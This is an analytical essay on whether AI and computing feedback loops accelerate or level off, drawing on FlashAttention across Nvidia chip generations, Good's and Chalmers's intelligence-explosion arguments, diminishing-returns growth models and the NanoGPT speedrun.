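# Whether successive feedback loops in technology compound or level off

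## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Many technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, and programmers now use AI to help write AI software. A feedback loop here means a process whose output is used to improve the process itself. Such loops tend to slow down as the easier improvements run out, but an advance in one technology can make new improvements possible in another that had slowed. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a chain of such advances makes progress keep accelerating or whether progress just continues without speeding up.

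A small example is FlashAttention, a widely used program for attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others and takes up much of a large language model's running time. The program splits the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, so it uses the larger, slower memory less often. Its second version reached up to 70 percent of the theoretical top speed of the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. On the next chip, the H100, the same version reached only 35 percent, according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024). The H100 had a new instruction for multiplying matrices, a new unit for moving data and a more compact number format. The old program used none of these, so the team rewrote it. According to the blog post that introduced *FlashAttention-3*, the new features alone could raise the speed from 350 trillion operations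 a second to between 540 and 570 trillion. Further techniques that relied on the new instructions raised the best result to 740 trillion, or 75 percent of the peak.

A program that runs at 70 percent of a chip's peak can become at most 1.4 times as fast on that chip, while one that runs at 35 percent can become almost 2.9 times as fast. The H100 therefore doubled the possible speedup from tuning. Rewriting the program to run at 75 percent then used up most of that speedup, leaving at most a factor of 1.3. These improvements are reopened gains, meaning gains that become available in one loop only because another loop has advanced. The same work has since resumed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, where *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a further 7 percent on average over FlashAttention-4.

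### Three loops and a claim about them

Faster attention forms a feedback loop only when the gain returns to its source, for instance when language models that run faster help someone write the next version of the attention program. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably belong to such a loop, so the existence of a loop is little evidence of whether gains will compound or level off.

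Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI helps to produce better algorithms, better training data and better ways of using a finished model, and these yield better AI on the same hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI helps companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them) to design better chips and processes, so the same number of factories produces more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials, and the extra chips are used to make better AI and robots. This loop can also run through money, because sales of computing power pay for more factories. The three categories apply to ordinary computers as well as AI, and they do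 not require full automation, since a loop in which machines do only a tenth of the work still exists, though it is weak.

The loops differ in how long a gain takes to feed back into further progress. Forethought's paper puts the main delay in the software loop at about three months, the time needed to train a leading model. A new chip technology takes many months to reach the factories and then build up a stock of chips, and a new factory takes years. The paper calls its choice of three loops somewhat arbitrary, and its appendix splits them further. In the split relevant to FlashAttention, algorithms fitted to new hardware belong to the slowest part of the software loop. The paper judges them a smaller source of progress than newly trained models and the refinements developers add after training.

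Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to stack, so that the earlier ones keep running when the later ones start. In footnote 11 they add that even if an earlier loop levels off, a later one will probably make further gains possible in it. Two more footnotes repeat the point for the other loops. The claim lends some support to the paper's larger thesis that better chips or more factories could still lead to very rapid AI progress if software alone proves too weak. They give rough probabilities, physical limits and scenarios for that thesis.

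The claim is about further gains, but it does not specify how large they are or how soon they come. Suppose each new generation of chips lets programmers double the speed of their software once, and a generation arrives every two years. Software speed then doubles every two years for as long as new chips keep coming. This is much better than a standstill, but it is not acceleration. Progress would accelerate only if each generation allowed a larger gain than the last, or if the generations arrived closer together.

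### Good's argument and the gap in it

An older argument, if correct, would settle the question. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, this machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

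The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. In his version, humans build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. Because that machine is a better designer than they are, it can build one that exceeds it by at least as much, and its successor can do the same. After enough rounds, the machines are far more intelligent than humans. The argument depends on each gain being at least as large as the last. Chalmers calls this assumption a proportionality thesis, meaning that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

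Suppose instead, as Chalmers also does, that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then to one of 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this series still designs a better one, as Good required, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers contrasts this with a series from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. In that series, computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, but the designers are programs running on the computers, so each doubling makes them work twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete within four years.

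"Machines that design better machines" describes both series equally well. The gap in Good's argument is that self-improvement alone does not determine the growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he leans towards proportionality. He argues that among humans, fairly small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design, as between Alan Turing and an average person. The example is suggestive, but it compares two people who face the same unsolved problems, so it doesn't show how much harder the problems become once someone like Turing has solved the first of them.

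### Four outcomes

"Compound" and "plateau" are too loose to tell such series apart, because together they cover four different outcomes. These outcomes are easiest to recognise on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400.

| Outcome | Performance at equal intervals | Doublings | Shape on a logarithmic scale |
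|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | 100, 150, 175, 187.5, 193.75 … | None; the limit is 200 | Flattens into a horizontal line |
| Slowing growth without a ceiling | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 … | After 1 interval, then 2 more, then 4 more | Keeps rising, but less and less steeply |
| Steady exponential growth | 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 … | One in every interval | A straight line |
| Acceleration | 100, 200, 800, 6,400, 102,400 … | One in the first interval, two in the second, three in the third | Bends upwards |

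People use "plateau" for both the first outcome, where growth approaches a ceiling, and the second, where growth slows but has no ceiling. These differ greatly in the long run, because growth without a ceiling eventually passes any number, while the first series never reaches 200. "Compound" is even more confusing, because money in a savings account compounds at a fixed rate, which is steady exponential growth, while writers on intelligence explosions usually mean that the growth rate itself rises.

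Part of the confusion comes from two ways of measuring growth, which Thorstad (2024) distinguishes in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Absolute growth is the amount added, and relative growth is the percentage added. In the steady exponential series, the amount added doubles at each step (100, 200, 400, 800) while the percentage stays at 100, so growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. In the stricter sense, growth accelerates when the percentage rises and each doubling takes less time than the last.

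Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to become a thousand times larger, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Progress can also be fast without accelerating. In the model presented in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more money and more researchers can speed up AI progress without changing whether its gains amplify themselves, and a self-amplifying process can at first be too slow for anyone to notice.

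Acceleration alone is also not an explosion in the strict sense. The last series in the table has a finite value at every date. Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity, on paper, after four years, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for that stronger case.

A technology may pass from one outcome to another. Thorstad illustrates this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and grew exponentially or even faster for much of the century. A model published in 1960 extrapolated this growth to an infinite population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The earlier growth still counts as acceleration, because the term only requires the curve to bend upwards for a while.

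Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. If a company's chips improve at a rising rate because the company doubles its research staff every year, the acceleration depends on the hiring and may well end with it. Only self-sustaining acceleration would prove Good right, since he imagined machines that had taken over the design work.

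### What to measure, and in what units

Chalmers concedes a further weakness in Good's argument. For any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. For example, if we count doublings since the start, the steady exponential series in the table becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is slowing growth without a ceiling. The four outcomes are therefore meaningful only once we have chosen a quantity to track. Computation is a convenient choice because engineers can count it.

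Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given result. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of training a language model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By their figures, better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so algorithmic efficiency on this task rose 700-fold. The factor could be quite different on a harder task.

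Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A Forethought paper from early 2025 estimates that physical computation for AI has recently grown by a factor of 4.2 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 12.6 a year, though the paper uses a rounder figure of 10.

Multiplying the two factors assumes that they can be told apart, but FlashAttention shows how easily they can be confused. The program reached 70 percent of peak speed on the A100, only 35 percent on the H100, and 75 percent on the H100 after it was rewritten. Anyone who measures physical computation by a chip's peak speed already counted nearly all of this improvement as hardware progress when the H100 went into service. Counting it again as algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice, unless the fall from 70 to 35 percent was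 first counted as a loss. The gain was real for anyone running the old program on the new chip, but a claim about reopened gains needs a stated baseline.

The last term, elasticity, is the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 percent change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If 1 percent more researchers make a field advance 0.5 percent faster, the elasticity is 0.5, and the field must quadruple its researchers to double its pace. Economists use such quantities to describe both parts of the FlashAttention example. Diminishing returns, written β, measure how quickly further improvement in a field gets harder as the field advances, as it did for programmers who had already brought the A100 to 70 percent of its peak. Spillover, written φ, measures how strongly the level of one technology speeds up research in another, as the H100 did for the same programmers.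 Both help determine loop strength, the percentage gain that an initial 1 percent gain produces after one full turn round the loops. If loop strength is above 1, growth accelerates.

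## Why a single loop slows down

Spillover needs two technologies, but most of the reasons for slowing down already appear in a single technology with a fixed number of people working on it. This section starts with that case.

### Ideas get harder to find

Let S be the level of the technology, such as the speed of a program, and dS/dt the amount that S gains per unit of time. A standard equation for a single loop is

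dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Cunningham and colleagues take this equation from a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). As the technology advances, the growth rate falls if β is above zero, stays constant if β is zero, and rises if β is below zero. β combines two opposing effects: progress uses up the easy ideas, but it also provides better tools for finding the next ones. β is positive when the first effect is larger.

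The solutions below start from S = 1.

| β | Level at time t | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | √(1 + 2t) | Four times as long | Slowing growth without a ceiling |
| 1 | 1 + t | Twice as long | Slowing growth without a ceiling |
| 0 | e^t | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| −1 | 1/(1 − t) | Half as long | Acceleration, infinite at t = 1 |

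For any positive β, the solution is S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), and for every β, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's series, in which the doublings take two years, one year and six months, therefore has a β of −1. With a β of 1, the tenth doubling takes 512 times as long as the first. But the technology never reaches a ceiling when β is positive. Even with a β of 5, it becomes ten times better after about 20,000 units of time.

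If the number of researchers is fixed, steady exponential growth requires β to be exactly zero, which Cunningham and colleagues call a knife-edge. Plenty of technologies have nevertheless grown exponentially for decades, and the usual explanation is that the number of researchers grew too. Suppose β is 2, progress is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number doubles every year. In the long run, the technology then doubles every two years, even though each improvement is harder than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research. Exponential growth is therefore weak evidence about β without data on the number of researchers.

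A feedback loop that relies on savings to fund more research can be too weak from the outset. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a hypothetical company that spends $10 million a year on making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3 percent more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. The savings go back into research, but they fund much less of it than was needed to produce them.

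### Hard ceilings

Some quantities have a maximum. A program that uses a share u of a chip's capacity, as FlashAttention does, can become at most 1/u times as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, which can at most double in speed if it starts at 50 percent efficiency.

Suppose that each month of tuning removes half of the remaining waste. The program's use of the chip goes from 50 percent to 75, 87.5 and 93.75 percent, and its speed goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, in the same proportions as the fixed-ceiling series in the table of four outcomes. No constant β fits these figures. If tuning removes waste continuously at this rate, the growth equation fits only if β equals 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of the chip in use. β is then 2 when the program uses half the chip, 4 at three quarters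 and 10 at 90 percent. Near the halfway point, a few rough measurements would not be enough to distinguish a hard ceiling from ordinary diminishing returns with a β of 2, even though speed can never exceed 2 under the ceiling and would keep rising without limit under diminishing returns.

The ceiling also applies to only one program and one measure of performance. An algorithm that reached the same result with a tenth of the operations would run ten times as fast without keeping the chip any busier. Cunningham and colleagues write that kernels are close to their limit, while researchers have improved the efficiency of other algorithms by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

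### Parts that do not improve

Most processes have several steps, and speeding up one of them leaves the others as slow as before. Engineers call the resulting limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a step takes up a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose attention takes up 40 percent of a language model's running time on an H100. The rewritten FlashAttention made this step about 2.1 times as fast. The model as a whole becomes only 1.27 times as fast. Even if attention took no time at all, the figure would be 1.67.

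Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI research. They divide the algorithms behind an AI system into two parts with efficiencies A1 and A2. The system needs both, so their costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI helps improve only A2. They think some such imbalance is very likely, because AI should help more with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with work whose results take many, such as designing a new model architecture.

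To see what happens, let A1 stay at 100 while A2 starts at 1 and follows the accelerating series from the table of outcomes.

| Interval | A2 | Overall efficiency A | Growth of A over the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.96 | 2.0-fold |
| 2 | 8 | 7.4 | 3.8-fold |
| 3 | 64 | 39 | 5.3-fold |
| 4 | 1,024 | 91 | 2.3-fold |
| 5 | 32,768 | 99.7 | 1.1-fold |

The whole system's efficiency grows faster and faster for three intervals, then stalls just below 100, even though A2 is growing faster than ever. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. An observer who tracked only overall efficiency would have had no warning after the third interval, when growth was at its fastest, but one who tracked costs would have seen the unassisted part rise from 1 percent of the total at the start to 39 percent. After the fifth interval, the unassisted part makes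 up nearly all of the cost, so doubling A1 would almost double the efficiency of the whole system.

Improvement can also slow when changing one part of a product forces changes to others. In *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011), McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik model a product as a set of linked components. Designers replace a component and those linked to it with random new versions, and keep the new versions only if their combined cost is lower. In the simplest version of the model, where each change affects d components, halving the cost takes 2^d times as many attempts in total. That means twice as many if each component stands alone, and eight times as many if each change affects three components.

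Over long periods, the solution of the growth equation grows like t^(1/β). In the components model, the inverse of cost grows like the number of attempts to the power 1/d. If attempts arrive at a steady rate, the two have the same form, with β equal to d. Steep diminishing returns can therefore come from how a product's components depend on each other, and not only from a shortage of ideas. A redesign that made the components more independent would then lower β.

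### The S-curve and the problem of recognising a plateau

Business writers usually draw this as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens. Richard Foster popularised it in his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, according to SKMurphy's *Chalk Talk*, a consultant's explanation of the model. At first most trials fail. Once developers understand what works, a given amount of effort yields fairly predictable gains. Later the gains shrink as the technology approaches physical or other limits.

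The horizontal axis of this curve shows effort, in hours or money. People often use calendar time instead, which can mislead. If a company doubles its research budget every year, progress may look steady while each dollar achieves less. If half the researchers leave, progress slows even though each hour of work achieves as much as before.

*Chalk Talk* advises developers to find their place on the curve by keeping a record of their efforts and results. If reliable progress has slowed considerably despite continued investment, they are probably reaching a limit. The rule is sensible, but the evidence suggests that a slowdown is an unreliable sign of a limit. In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992), a study of disk-drive makers, Clayton Christensen found that different firms hit the apparent limit of the same component at different levels of performance. Some gave up early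 on ferrite heads, an older type of part that reads and writes the disk, while others kept improving them for years. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Sood and Tellis found that many technologies do not follow an S-curve. Their performance improved in irregular steps, with long standstills followed by sudden jumps. A flat stretch may therefore mean that a technology is exhausted, that one group of engineers is stuck, or that a jump has not come yet.

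The flattening is no easier to see in advance. Early on, an S-curve differs little from exponential growth, though *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* exaggerates slightly when it claims that the first half looks exactly exponential. In the logistic curve, the most common formula for an S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a level of 50, a technology with a ceiling of 1,000 grows at 95 percent of its original rate, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 grows at 99.5 percent. Few measurements of technical progress are precise enough to distinguish these rates, although the final levels differ tenfold.

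Stacking one S-curve on another, as *Chalk Talk* does with spreadsheets, can also combine improvements in different things. Mainframe programs recalculated a table automatically, VisiCalc (1979) let one person edit it and see the effect at once, and browser-based tools let several people edit it together. Each stage overcame a limit of the one before, but improved something different. A rising line through all three describes how useful spreadsheets became to customers, but it can't show that recalculation, or any other single measure, rose past its plateau.

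### A loop measured on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, avoids several of these problems because its measure and hardware stay the same. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100 chips until its prediction error on unseen text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. They can change the model's architecture, the training method and the low-level code. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 to 1.43 minutes over that period, a 31-fold speedup. According to Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), Yiping Wang posted in June 2026 that an AI system from a group called Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

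The contest has slowed a great deal in calendar time. The record fell from 45 minutes to about three in the first eight months, which is nearly four halvings at about two months each. The next halving took roughly fourteen months. METR's classification of the records suggests that much of the early pace came from catching up with published research. The first 20 records mostly imported or adapted techniques that already existed elsewhere. Only one was an invention. It was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's internal weights during training, which developers of much larger models have since adopted. A third of the later records were inventions. By METR's count, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and invented ideas 1.6 times.

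The contest also had a temporary plateau. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months with no change in the chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes the fall to sixteen changes, none of which saved more than about four seconds. Ten concerned the model or its training, and six were engineering changes, including the adoption of FlashAttention-3, which had existed since 2024 and saved about three seconds.

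If METR's (2026) estimates of the effort behind the records are right, the flat months of 2025 were probably a lull in the work rather than a standstill in the technology. METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records and had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. For the records since January 2025, each 1 percent speedup took an estimated 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Over this period the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which doubled S, so diminishing returns should have multiplied the work needed for each further percent by 2^β. The work needed hardly changed, which puts β close to zero. METR also found that the average return to effort was stable over any sizeable stretch of this period.

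The estimate is shaky, however. With a β of 0.5, the effort required would have risen by only 41 percent, which could easily go unnoticed in these data. The AI model's estimates agreed only weakly with the contestants' own, and its total was about 37 percent too low. One contestant said he had also spent some 500 hours in a year on background thinking and conversation, which he didn't assign to any particular record. METR puts the recorded work of all contestants over two years at 1,650 hours. Its researchers find it surprising that the effort stayed stable and doubt it would do so over a wider range.

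Over the whole contest, the cost of a 1 percent speedup did rise, from about $200 before January 2025 to $2,500 later. But the early contestants were mostly copying, and the $200 leaves out what other people had already spent on the research. METR estimates that an original change takes roughly eight times as much work per percent as a copied one, so much of the rise may reflect the move from copying to inventing.

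The contest is also a weak feedback loop. Faster training lets contestants test more ideas on the same chips, but one contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." People came up with those ideas, and the loop could sustain itself only if AI systems found them instead.

### Agents and low-hanging fruit

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 list an AI agent, a system that works through a long task by itself, alongside a human contributor. METR judged all four to be fairly shallow improvements, though no shallower than a random sample of recent human ones. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), both of METR, explain how agents could make real discoveries and still run out of them quickly. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an agent can reach only the share λ that hangs low enough.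 If h is the amount of searching people have done and a is the amount agents have done, each adjusted for how quickly they find apples, then

apples remaining = λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones. Suppose λ is 0.3 and no people are searching. The agent works quickly at first, but it can never reach 70 percent of the apples, so running it twice doesn't double the gain. Each unit of human effort still removes a constant fraction of the apples that are left. If the agent searches ten times as fast per dollar as people do, Cunningham and Shetty's formula for dividing a budget implies stopping the agent once it has picked about three quarters of the apples within its reach, and spending the rest of the money on people. A better agent has a higher λ and brings another one-time jump.

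The growth equation describes a technology with a single number, S. The apple-picking model needs two, because two equally fast programs can have different improvements left in them. An agent should gain less from a program that other agents have already worked on than from an equally fast one that only people have tuned. This matters for any forecast that extends an agent's early gains at the same rate.

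METR tested six models on the speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and spending up to $10,000 on a run. It calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget above which human work achieves more than the agent for the same money. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up under repeated timing, so their horizons were zero. The best results came from Opus 4.8, with a speedup of about 1.5 percent and a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5, with about 1 percent and $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs."

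The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed price of human progress. If people needed only $1,000 for a 1 percent speedup, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would be $14,400. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the agents' costs in most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that money. The shape of the curves is more informative, but it only partly supports the apple-picking model. Progress slowed early, as the model predicts, but for the newer agents, each doubling of spending still brought roughly similar gains even after spending reached thousands of dollars. The model's formula implies a fixed ceiling, and none is visible in these curves. Runs of $10,000 are too short to tell whether one exists.

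Larger differences appear between generations of agents. The AI company Prime Intellect runs agents on a related contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models as of August 2026. Opus 4.8 took three days to reach 3,018 steps. Anthropic's newer Fable 5 reached 3,010 within a day and 2,726 after almost nine days. A higher λ would produce this pattern, but newer models may also have seen more of the human solutions during training. METR found such contamination when it started agents from an older speedrun record.

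Cunningham and Shetty also work out when such jumps would become self-sustaining. They measure an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of that length improves the agent's research enough to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. Each jump leads to a larger one if many improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach, and the jumps shrink if few do.

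A human discovery can also create new improvements for agents to find, an effect that Cunningham and Shetty mention but the formula leaves out. Muon, for example, came with settings that nobody had yet tuned. In an earlier set of runs, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

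## How new hardware reopens gains in software

A new chip can open up gains in software in two ways. It may have features that existing programs don't use, so programmers can adapt those programs to get the same results faster. It may also be powerful enough to justify a different method that brought little benefit on less powerful computers. Adapting a program can at best bring it up to the chip's peak speed, but a better method isn't bound by that limit, and its advantage can keep growing as computers become more powerful.

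### Nine versions of one program

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, ask what will make computers faster once engineers can no longer rely on shrinking the components. In one example, a programmer makes step-by-step improvements to a program that multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers, without changing the computer. The timings below, for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, come from a classroom version of this example. Gu's *Algorithm Engineering* traces that version to Leiserson's course at MIT and to the dissertation of Tao Schardl, a co-author of the 2020 paper.

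| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speedup over the previous version | Share of the processor's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.0008% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Work shared among the cores | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Matrices split into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 12.6% |
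| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

The program's running time falls from almost six hours to less than half a second, making it about 53,000 times faster. C is faster than Python because a compiler translates the program into machine instructions beforehand, while Python decodes each step as it runs. Reordering the loops lets the program read neighbouring numbers from memory one after another. Splitting the matrices into blocks keeps the numbers in fast memory for longer. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

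Only part of this speedup depends on newer hardware. Processors with several cores and wide vector instructions became common in the 2000s and 2010s, and using them makes the program about 60 times as fast. The remaining factor of about 900 comes from steps that would also have helped on a single-core processor of the 1990s, so it is a backlog of unused improvements rather than gains reopened by new hardware. Such backlogs can build up because a programmer who expects a faster chip next year has little reason to spend months on tuning.

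Even the 60-fold speedup only recovers speed the processor already offered. A program written for one core uses only that core, so it reaches a smaller share of the processor's peak speed whenever a manufacturer adds cores. Dividing the work among the cores makes up for this loss. The last version in the table runs at 42 percent of the peak, so no further change can make it more than 2.4 times as fast on this computer. Intel's library for such calculations is slightly slower, at 40 percent.

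Some of these improvements carry over to later chips. A program that divides its work among all available cores can use the extra cores of the next processor without a rewrite, but vector instructions chosen by hand for one processor may have to change for the next.

### FlashAttention on three generations of chips

FlashAttention's programmers fit it so closely to the chip that they have to rewrite it for each major generation. The first version, *FlashAttention* (2022), produced the same results as standard attention with far fewer reads and writes to slow memory. A survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), reports a speedup of two to three times over the standard program in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. It also warns that the later speedups depend on particular chips. Version 3, for example, gains further speed from 8-bit arithmetic, which the A100 and older chips don't support.

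Version 4 of FlashAttention is for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) report a top speed of 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71 percent of the chip's peak. The table shows the best result on each chip.

| Chip | Peak (trillion operations a second) | Best version | Speed reached | Share of peak | Largest speedup still possible |
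|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2 | about 220 | 70% | 1.4 |
| H100 | about 990 | 3 | 740 | 75% | 1.3 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4 | 1,613 | 71% | 1.4 |

From the A100 to the B200, the best speed achieved rose 7.3-fold and the chips' peak speed rose 7.2-fold, so nearly all of the increase came from the chips. But new chips alone would not have been enough. Version 2 ran only about 1.6 times as fast on the H100 as on the A100, although peak speed had more than tripled. Rewriting the software made attention about 2.1 times as fast, which only kept the software from falling behind the chips.

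Refitting software to new hardware cannot accelerate progress by itself. A program that starts at 35 percent of the hardware's peak performance can gain at most a factor of 2.9 from using it better, however many generations of chips follow. Spread over ten generations, that is at most an average of 11 percent per generation on top of the growth in peak performance.

Rewriting software faster for each new chip would not increase the long-run rate of improvement. Suppose chip makers double peak speed every two years and programmers take a year to catch up. If AI agents could rewrite the program overnight, users would get each gain a year earlier, but speed would still double every two years. Zadouri and colleagues have already removed one source of delay by writing FlashAttention-4 in a Python-based language that compiles 20 to 30 times as fast as the older C++ approach. Rewriting software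 for new chips could contribute to acceleration only indirectly, for example if faster software helped engineers bring out the next chip sooner.

A growing gain from rewriting can also be a bad sign, because it can reflect incompatibility between chips. Version 3 relies on matrix instructions that the B200 does not support, so it cannot run there as written, and the calculated gain from rewriting it is infinite. Compared with programs that do run on the B200, version 4 is up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a program in Triton, a language for writing such code.

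### When only part of the chip gets faster

The table compares programs with the chip's peak speed for multiplying matrices, but attention also involves other work. It multiplies two matrices to get a score for each pair of words, applies an exponential function to every score, and then multiplies matrices again. Each processing unit of the B200 performs 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as on the H100, but still computes only 16 exponentials per cycle.

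Zadouri and colleagues calculate that a typical block of attention on the B200 needs 1,024 cycles of matrix multiplication and 1,024 cycles of exponentials. On the H100, the same multiplication would take 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could finish while it was still running. On the B200, a program that did these steps one after the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time. Version 4 therefore works on two blocks at once, multiplying matrices for one while it computes exponentials for the other. It also approximates 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial, which other parts of the chip can evaluate. The approximation technique is old, but it helps here because matrix multiplication has become so fast.

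Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model. In this pass, moving data through the chip's shared memory takes about 30 percent longer than multiplying the matrices. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the matrix units can be busy at most 77 percent of the time. On the B200, two groups of threads can share one multiplication so that each loads less data, which cuts the excess to about 5 percent and raises the limit to 95 percent. The practical ceiling can therefore be well below the advertised peak, and programmers can raise it by finding ways to use new hardware features.

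One improvement in version 4 also works on older chips. The blocks of work differ in length, and starting the longest ones first shortens the total time. This order made attention 4 to 14 percent faster on the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100. It is therefore a new gain, not one that new hardware reopened.

The B300, a later Blackwell chip than the GB200, has 1.5 times the peak speed for 4-bit arithmetic and computes exponentials twice as fast, but its special memory for intermediate results is no larger. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that attention does not become 1.5 times as fast. In one test, the B300 reached 2,945 trillion operations a second, slightly less than the GB200's 2,998 trillion. The B300 in these tests also had 148 processing units instead of 152, so a program that divides its work for 152 units leaves a few pieces for a second round,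 during which most of the chip is idle. Once the program was recompiled for 148 units, the B300 exceeded 3,100 trillion in two other tests. The faster exponentials also reduce the time that version 4's polynomial saves, so a new chip can make earlier tuning redundant.

Once programmers have adapted the program to new hardware, the remaining gains are uneven. Stashuk and colleagues achieved an average improvement of 7 percent on the B200. Their forward pass improved by 13 percent for full attention, but it was 1.5 percent slower than version 4 for attention that links each word only to earlier ones.

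### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

New hardware can make a different method practical, as it did with neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had worked out most of the components, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's internal weights after an error, and convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern everywhere in an image. But training a large network on ordinary processors took too long. Meanwhile, manufacturers developed graphics processors for video games. These chips repeat the same arithmetic for many pixels at once, and neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming processors in less than a week, and it won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

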